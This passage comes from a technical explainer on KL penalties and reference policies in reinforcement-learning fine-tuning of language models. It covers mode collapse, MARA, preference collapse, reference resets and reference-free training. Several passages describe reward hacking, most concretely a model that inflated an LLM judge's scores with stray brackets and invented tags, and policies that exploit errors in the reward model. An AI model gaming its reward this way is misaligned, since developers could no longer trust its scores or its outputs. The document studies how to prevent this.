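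Variety also rises at first in the table, because a moderate tilt moves probability from A, which is common, to responses that were rare. So reward doesn't always make a model more repetitive. But as β falls, probability eventually concentrates on the best response unless several tie for best. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as only opposing the pressure to concentrate, with careful tuning needed to balance the two.

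### Training can collapse further than the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with several values of β and random seeds. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already gave more often.

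This is good evidence of collapse, but the theory of the optimum explains only part of it. The exact solution keeps the odds of 1 against 2 where they started. Any run that settled on 2 reversed those odds, so it can't have reached that solution. An older example from Khalifa and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They rewarded a model for any text containing the word "Paris", without a KL penalty, and it learned to repeat "Paris" as often as possible, although one mention was enough for the full reward.

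Wang, Shen and colleagues studied this kind of collapse in a model small enough to analyse (*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, 2025). In their main test, a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) had to find a path between two nodes in a 100-node network. It learned first from example paths and then by policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 for an invalid one. Without a KL penalty, its paths became less varied throughout training, even after it had solved every training problem.

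At that stage every path the model generates earns the same reward, but training still changes the paths' probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that, with these rewards and no penalty, the training loss is the same as for supervised training on the correct paths the model has just produced. Training therefore raises the probability of any path the model happens to generate, and chance differences between paths can build up.

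A KL penalty counteracts this drift, because it makes the reference odds the only optimum among tied paths. Wang and colleagues found that it preserves variety and, if the starting model is reasonably capable, helps with problems the model hasn't seen, though it sometimes lowers accuracy. In the exact solution that loss can be tiny. If the reference model is right half the time, the tilted policy is right 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1, with the odds among correct paths unchanged. But a small β also corrects chance drift only weakly, so a penalty weak enough to let training remove the errors may be too weak to preserve variety.

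Wang and colleagues' alternative is Q-learning, which trains a model to predict the future reward from each possible next step. When individual steps were rewarded, the model still produced varied paths at perfect training accuracy. When only the finished path was rewarded, its predictions became biased. They saw the same patterns in Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, but these problems are much simpler than open-ended writing.

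### Rewriting the reward

If the target is at fault, a developer can choose another one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses that reach it, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

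The bonus for rarity exactly offsets the higher probability the reference model gives z, so all good responses become equally probable in the new optimum. Rewards below the threshold do not change. If A and D are both correct and β = 0.001, raising D's reward from 1 to 1.0023 changes the odds from 10:1 in A's favor to even.

On the task with two integers, the model in many of the MARA runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often while keeping the right format. MARA also did well on a less artificial task, in which GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward model. They then tested it on open-ended questions, using a second reward model and several measures of variety, and compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm.

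| Method | Training reward | Second reward model | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The gains in quality look stronger than the gains in variety. Each count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so MARA with the usual penalty could easily have beaten GRPO by chance. MARA's lead with the reversed penalty is more convincing, at nearly two standard errors of the difference. Every method produced answers that varied less in meaning than the starting model's.

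In a third experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an algorithm that trains a language model of chemistry to propose drug molecules. With the same number of reward evaluations, the combination found on average 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT alone, across two tasks and two score thresholds. It didn't find more structural types of molecule. On one task the number of types fell from 67 to 59, although results varied widely between runs.

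MARA treats all responses above the threshold as equally good. In the original four-response example, with a threshold of 2 and β = 0.1, it gives C and D half the probability each, for an expected reward of 2.5, compared with 3 under the ordinary tilted policy. It also spreads probability evenly over texts rather than ideas, so if one good idea has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has ten, the first gets 99% of the probability.

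The more serious objection is that MARA removes the KL penalty's protection against faulty rewards for any response that scores above the threshold. If the reward model mistakenly scores a million strings of gibberish above it, the exact MARA optimum makes each of them as probable as the best ordinary answer, so the policy produces almost nothing else. In practice, the algorithm adjusts only responses that the model samples, which may keep it away from such strings for a long time. The objection is much weaker for answers that a program can check.

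*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* instead divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, to make probabilities proportional to rewards. For A to D, they would be 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This works only if the divisor is held constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise the probabilities cancel, the average becomes the sum of all the rewards, and every policy that covers all the outcomes scores the same. Unlike the tilted policy, the result also depends on the reward's zero point. Adding 1 to every reward changes the four probabilities to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

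A third option is to keep the penalty but change the reference. *SAGE* reshapes the reference at points where several lines of reasoning look plausible, to encourage the less common ones. It keeps the penalty because models trained without one can exploit flaws in the reward.

### Should the spread match people's preferences?

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) raised an earlier objection to the KL penalty, based on fairness, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Suppose the prompt is "Please suggest a drink" and 51% of people prefer coffee to tea. A policy that maximises reward alone always suggests coffee. Xiao and colleagues think a model should suggest coffee 51% of the time, matching the preferences the reward model has learned.

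The KL penalty doesn't achieve this, because the tilted policy's proportions also depend on the reference model's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 51% preference for coffee corresponds to a reward difference of 0.04. If the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time, the tilted policy suggests it 80.6% of the time at β = 1 and 99.5% at β = 0.01. Xiao and colleagues call the near-disappearance of the minority's choice "preference collapse", and point out that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

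To fix this, they replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus whose coefficient is 1, which makes each response's probability proportional to exp(r). This is equivalent to using a uniform default at β = 1, and it gives the 51–49 split exactly. Because a uniform default gives too much probability to gibberish, they apply the method only among responses that resemble natural language. Compared with standard RLHF, it reduced the divergence between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method is designed to reduce this divergence, so the result confirms that the training works but doesn't show that anyone is better served.

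Matching the population can serve individuals badly. If 80% of people want coffee, 20% want tea, and the model can't tell who wants which, always suggesting coffee pleases 80% of them. Suggesting coffee only 80% of the time pleases 68%, because the model offers tea to many people who want coffee. Matching makes more sense when the question is about the population. Xiao and colleagues mention a restaurant chain that is deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Even so, one answer that states the percentages would be more useful to the chain than a random draw from them.

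### Which advice suits which use

A later reply in the forum thread suggested that the disagreement is mostly about whether a language model is meant to make decisions in the world or to model a distribution over texts. That seems right, and many products need both.

The bounded reading is the better guide when the model has one chance to act and the reward is trustworthy, as when it chooses a tool, submits a program that will run once or finds the shortest route through a maze. In these tasks, any probability the model gives to worse answers lowers the expected reward, so the developer should reduce it as far as the search budget allows. Spread among equally good answers is harmless but not worth preserving.

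A model should settle on an answer to factual questions too, even when the facts are uncertain. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely should tell every caller so, rather than predict rain to 70% of them and sunshine to the rest. Bayes' rule doesn't justify splitting the forecasts, because it covers only what to believe about the weather, and the forecaster must still decide what to tell callers. Korbak and colleagues don't need this separate decision because they treat the response itself as the unknown, which suits a model meant to produce typical text.

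The Bayesian reading is right for a developer who wants to simulate survey respondents or generate realistic customers for testing a product. That developer needs the tuned model to keep the reference model's proportions wherever the evidence doesn't bear on them. Always giving the most common reply would misrepresent the population, and so would giving every acceptable reply equally often.

Brainstorming and drug discovery fit neither reading well. A chemist wants many good candidates, including those the starting model rarely proposes, but the tilted policy keeps the starting model's relative odds between equally good candidates. The first commenter's advice to reward the set of proposals, or to penalise similarity to earlier ones, is best here. MARA is a simpler substitute when the developer can check quality reliably.

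The second commenter's caution deserves more weight when nobody can check the answers. Suppose a rater who can't tell whether A or D is true gives them the same score, and the reference model produces A ten times as often as D. Those odds may reflect what the people who wrote the training text knew, or equally a popular misconception, and the developer can't tell which from the reward or the KL penalty. If they reflect knowledge, evening them out would discard the only evidence available.

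## Should the reference stay fixed during training?

Preserving the reference model's odds makes sense only if the reference model stays the same, and in many training runs it doesn't. Some developers freeze the reference throughout training, some replace it now and then with a recent copy of the policy, and others drop it along with the penalty. With exact optimisation, repeated replacement eventually produces almost the same policy as having no penalty, even though it looks like a compromise between the other two approaches.

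### Repeated tilting

Suppose training finds the tilted policy exactly. The developer then makes that policy the new reference and trains again with the same rewards and the same β. The new round multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) a second time, so (writing ∝ for "proportional to")

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(2r(y)/β)

and after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

One round with the original reference and a penalty coefficient of β/k has the same solution. The table shows the four-response example over several rounds at β = 1. For the last column, we assume that D's reward is an error and that people value D at 0.

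| Rounds at β = 1 | Equivalent β in one round | Expected reward | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) | True average if D is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.763 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.884 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.546 | 0.341 | 1.655 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.843 | 0.122 | 2.372 | 0.269 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.000 | <0.001 | 2.994 | <0.001 |

The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total, because the number of rounds is unlimited. If the rounds continued forever, the divergences from the successive references would add up to only 1.06 nats, while the policy would end up 2.996 nats from the original reference. Smaller steps reduce the sum further. Twenty rounds at β = 10 reach the same policy as two rounds at β = 1, but their divergences add up to 0.09 nats instead of 0.87.

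This is awkward for the bounded-rationality reading. Under Ortega and Braun's additivity condition, a decision uses the same total resources however it is divided into steps. KL divergence has this property when each step rules options out, but not when a step only shifts probability among them. In the table, the first two rounds have divergences of 0.531 and 0.341 nats, and their sum is 0.782 less than the 1.655 nats for moving to the same policy directly. The difference equals the reward gained in the second round divided by β. A developer who keeps replacing the reference therefore gets a lower total divergence by moving in small steps, although the final policy is the same.

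### The latest policy is not the marginal prior

Replacing the reference with a copy of the current policy differs from optimising the default as Genewein and colleagues do, although the default follows the policy in both cases. Their default averages the policy over situations, whereas a copied reference keeps a separate distribution for every prompt.

In the example with two kinds of user, the way the developer updates the reference determines which answer B-users end up getting. Suppose 80% of users want A, the starting policy gives everyone A 80% of the time, and β = 1. After one round of training, B-users get B 40% of the time. If the developer then copies the policy as the new reference, the reference for B-users also gives B 40% of the time, and after the fifth round they get B 97% of the time. If the developer instead averages the policy over all users, B becomes rarer in the reference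 with each round, until B-users always get A.

Repeated copying therefore removes the penalty slowly, whereas an optimised default with the same inputs as the policy removes it at once.

### Resets in practice

ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, replaces the reference with a copy of a recent policy to keep training from stalling. It also clears the optimiser's state, which is its running record of past gradients. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), progress with a fixed reference stops after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL term comes to dominate the objective.

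*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA used such resets. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 maths, coding, science, logic and instruction-following tasks, in eight successive runs totalling about 16,000 GPU hours. The team reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The final model scored roughly 15% higher than the starting model on maths, 14% on coding and 55% on logic puzzles.

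It is hard to tell how much the resets contributed, because between runs the team also added data, changed the reward, varied the number of responses per prompt and lengthened the context. The cleanest comparison is between the first two runs. When the team extended the first run without a reset, its score on a set of programming problems dropped sharply. When they reset and continued with the same settings, validation scores kept rising. But this reset also cleared the optimiser's state, so the new reference may not have caused the improvement.

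The exact solution can't explain the benefit either, because the penalty coefficient was only 0.0001. If the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that always solves it has a divergence of at least 6.9 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.0007 against a reward of 1. A frozen reference would hardly discourage that policy, so the problem must arise during training, before the policy reaches the exact solution. One possible cause is the K3 estimator, which the team used in the loss. If the policy samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.00001 and the reference gives 0.5, K3 is about 50,000, and that single token adds 5 to the loss before averaging.

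Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested resets more directly. They used a learned reward model to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and a separate "gold" reward model to judge the summaries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold model scored a model's summary above the reference summary.

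| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, frozen reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, updated reference | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, frozen reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reset reference | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resets helped a great deal in three of the four cases. Ackermann and colleagues also derived the equivalence between k rounds at β and one round at β/k, and checked it by training the smaller Pythia model with a frozen reference and a range of weaker penalties. None of these runs did as well as the resets. Since the two methods have the same exact optimum, the advantage of resets must come from the path that training takes.

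They suggest that long training between resets leads the model to a flat region, where small parameter changes barely alter the reward. In one run, both the gradient and the reward model's errors on the current policy's responses shrank after the reward had levelled off, so the next round began with a more accurate reward. The explanation fits these measurements, but their proof that flatness goes with accuracy assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and a reward model can also be wrong in a flat region. On a second dataset of general instructions, resets did about as well as an ordinary KL penalty for two model sizes and worse for the largest (49.2% against 52.8%).

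*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) had already proposed updating the reference for DPO, because the curvature of DPO's loss decreases as the model moves away from its reference. Its remedy, trust-region DPO, either copies the model into the reference after a set number of steps or repeatedly blends a fraction of the model's parameters into the reference. In tests by Ackermann and colleagues, updating the reference changed DPO's results by less than two points in either direction. They speculate that DPO benefits less because it has no separate reward model whose sharp peaks a policy could exploit.

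### Training without a reference

*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists three successors of GRPO that drop the KL penalty, including DAPO (2025). The usual argument for dropping it is that it keeps the model too close to its reference to learn better reasoning. In the paper's mathematics tests on three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, DAPO's average scores were 1.5, 1.6 and 5.2 points higher than GRPO's. These scores don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty, because DAPO also loosens the limit on how much an update may raise a token's probability and skips problems that the model always or never solves.

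An experiment with addition shows more clearly how a penalty can block learning. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, taught a small model (85 million parameters) to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight digits. Success depended on a few "critical" tokens, where the model was prone to treating a long number as a shorter one. A mistake there almost always made the answer wrong. The original model's predictions were also noticeably less certain for those tokens than for the rest.

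With an ordinary KL penalty, the model often learned the right choice at a critical token and then drifted back towards its original probabilities. Vassoyan and colleagues multiplied the penalty on each token by a power of the reference's certainty, which is 1 when the reference puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it spreads its probability evenly. The model then learned much faster and kept the right choices. In decision-theoretic terms, they reduced the penalty per nat of divergence from the default policy wherever that policy was unsure. The method doesn't help where the reference is confident in a wrong token, and the comparison doesn't show whether a smaller uniform penalty would have worked as well.

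However, the penalty can be too weak. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO worked best with a considerably weaker constraint than earlier projects had used, but that weakening it slightly further could quickly make the model degenerate. At the best strength, DPO did better than the reference-free variants they tried. They also replaced the usual reference with more capable models, which helped only when the new reference resembled the model in training, for instance in its architecture or training text.

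The risk of removing the penalty depends largely on the reward. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one gives the same score however strange the preceding text is. A learned reward model, or a language model acting as judge, may be reliable only on text similar to its training data. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on the same school mathematics problems with each kind of reward. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

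| Restraint in training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty hurt the smaller model and made no real difference to the larger one. When a judge scored them, the larger model without a penalty lost nearly all its ability because it learned to get higher scores by adding stray brackets and invented tags. The gradient penalty, which steers training away from steep regions and uses no reference model, had the best results in every column.

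Checkable rewards have weaknesses too. In these experiments the program also gave points for correct formatting, and without restraint the smaller model concentrated too much on those easy points. On a harder set of mathematics problems, after early gains, unrestrained training slowly improved accuracy on the easiest fifth of the questions but reduced it on the hardest fifth from 15.2% to 14.3%. Checkable answers remove most of the need for a guard against reward error, but there are still other reasons for a fixed reference, such as keeping correct answers varied or preserving old abilities.

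Practice has moved in the same direction. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 models whose developers use no KL penalty towards a reference. In tests for TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA disagree in part. They argue that removing the penalty suits models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, but that a model which already reasons coherently still benefits from a small one.

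### Anchoring the penalty at the sampler

A newer concern is that the model being trained diverges from the policy that generated its training data. When a model works through long tasks with tools, episodes take minutes and finish at unpredictable times, so many machines generate responses with slightly old copies of the model while others train the current one. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains, even with identical parameters. Lambert reports that training in TMax was stable with fewer than five turns per episode and grew less stable beyond ten.

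The usual correction multiplies each response's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to the probability it had when a machine sampled it. These ratios become extreme over long responses. Developers clip them, which biases the update. In September 2026 Zhang proposed KL-regularised policy optimisation (KLPO), which makes the sampling policy μ the reference. For a score f, such as the reward, the optimum is μ tilted by exp(f/β). Taking logarithms gives one equation for every response:

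β log [π(y) / μ(y)] = f(y) − c

where c is a constant for the prompt, equal to β log Z. KLPO squares the difference between the two sides, averages it over responses from μ, and adjusts π to reduce it. The probability ratio now appears only inside a logarithm, and no response needs an extreme weight.

Computing the constant c would require a sum over all responses, so KLPO replaces it with the value that gives the smallest average error, which is the mean score under μ plus β KL(μ || π). For whole responses, estimating this value takes several samples per prompt. Zhang therefore also works token by token, with f as the token's advantage, which is the change the token makes to the expected final reward under μ. Advantages average zero under μ, so c reduces to β times the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of μ and π. This divergence can be calculated or estimated, so one response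 per prompt is enough.

As the first section showed, tilting tokens by expected reward gives the wrong policy when the reference is fixed. A moving reference corrects this mistake over time. In the two-token example at β = 0.5, the first exact update again cuts the probability of u from 55% to 13%, but it also makes the policy more likely to follow u with the token that gives D. If the machines then sample from the new policy, u has the higher advantage, and its probability rises to 59% after the second update and 92% after the third.

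KLPO's sampler follows the policy, so KLPO continually replaces the reference and the tilting repeats. KLPO makes each update more stable but does not limit how far the model finally moves from where it began. To get the same kind of stability without a penalty, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 ignore the gradients of tokens whose probabilities have drifted too far from the sampler's.

### Several references at once

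A developer can also penalise divergence from several models together. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. Let the weights α_i add up to one, and let the penalty be β Σ α_i KL(π || π_i). Since the weights add up to one, the weighted log-ratios combine:

Σ_i α_i log [π(y) / π_i(y)] = log [ π(y) / Π_i π_i(y)^α_i ]

The problem is then the ordinary one with a single reference, the normalised geometric average of the models, and the optimum is

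π*(y) ∝ Π_i π_i(y)^α_i exp(r(y)/β)

In the marginal-prior theory, the optimised default is an arithmetic average of the policies. It is the single reference that minimises the average KL divergence for those policies. Finding the best policy given several references also means minimising an average of KL divergences, but over the policy instead of the reference.

Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, and one gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the other 0.1%. With equal weights, the arithmetic average is 45% and the normalised geometric average is 8.7%. If the second model gave "yes" zero probability, the arithmetic average would still be 45%, but the geometric average would be zero. The geometric average rules out any response to which at least one model gives zero probability, while the arithmetic average rules out a response only if every model does. *Theoretical Analysis of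 KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* shows that reversing each penalty to KL(π_i || π) also leads to the arithmetic average.

The geometric average is appealing as a guard against bad behaviour because any one model can rule out a response by giving it zero probability. But it can also exaggerate agreement between models. If one model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the geometric average always produces the second response, which is neither model's most likely response.

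The same formula shows how to combine a frozen reference with a moving one. If the original reference has weight 1 − α and the latest policy has weight α, each round keeps a fraction α of the accumulated tilt and adds r/β, so the total approaches 1/(1 − α) times r/β. With equal weights and β = 1, the policy never gets past the second row of the table of repeated rounds, however long training continues. The frozen part of the penalty limits how far the policy can move in total, while the moving part still slows each step.

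### When to replace the reference

On the Bayesian reading, replacing a prior with its posterior is the normal way to take in new evidence, but using the same evidence again is a mistake. Suppose raters prefer D to C 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. Fitting DPO exactly to these comparisons at β = 1 multiplies the odds of D against C by e. If the developer then copies the model into the reference before each of two more fits to the same comparisons, this multiplies the odds by e³ in total. A single fit would give the same result if raters preferred D 95% of the time, yet no new comparisons have been collected. Dropping the penalty is the limit in which the same evidence is counted infinitely many times.

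A bounded decision-maker has a better reason to replace its default. After training, a frozen reference still penalizes a departure that no longer takes any effort. If the penalty represents the developer's work in checking an unfamiliar model, it makes sense to replace the reference once someone has tested the new version, rather than on a fixed schedule of training steps. If the penalty represents lost abilities, the original model remains the right comparison, because a new reference does not restore them.

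A reference that moves with the policy stops protecting against errors in the learned reward. When D is worthless, the average true reward falls with every repeated round, even though the divergence measured in each round is smaller than in the one before. Ackermann and colleagues found that a limited number of resets can still improve the true reward on summaries, but they had a gold model to measure it with. Without one, a developer who relies on a learned reward should collect ratings of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them before moving the reference. The reference can then move to where the reward is known to be accurate.
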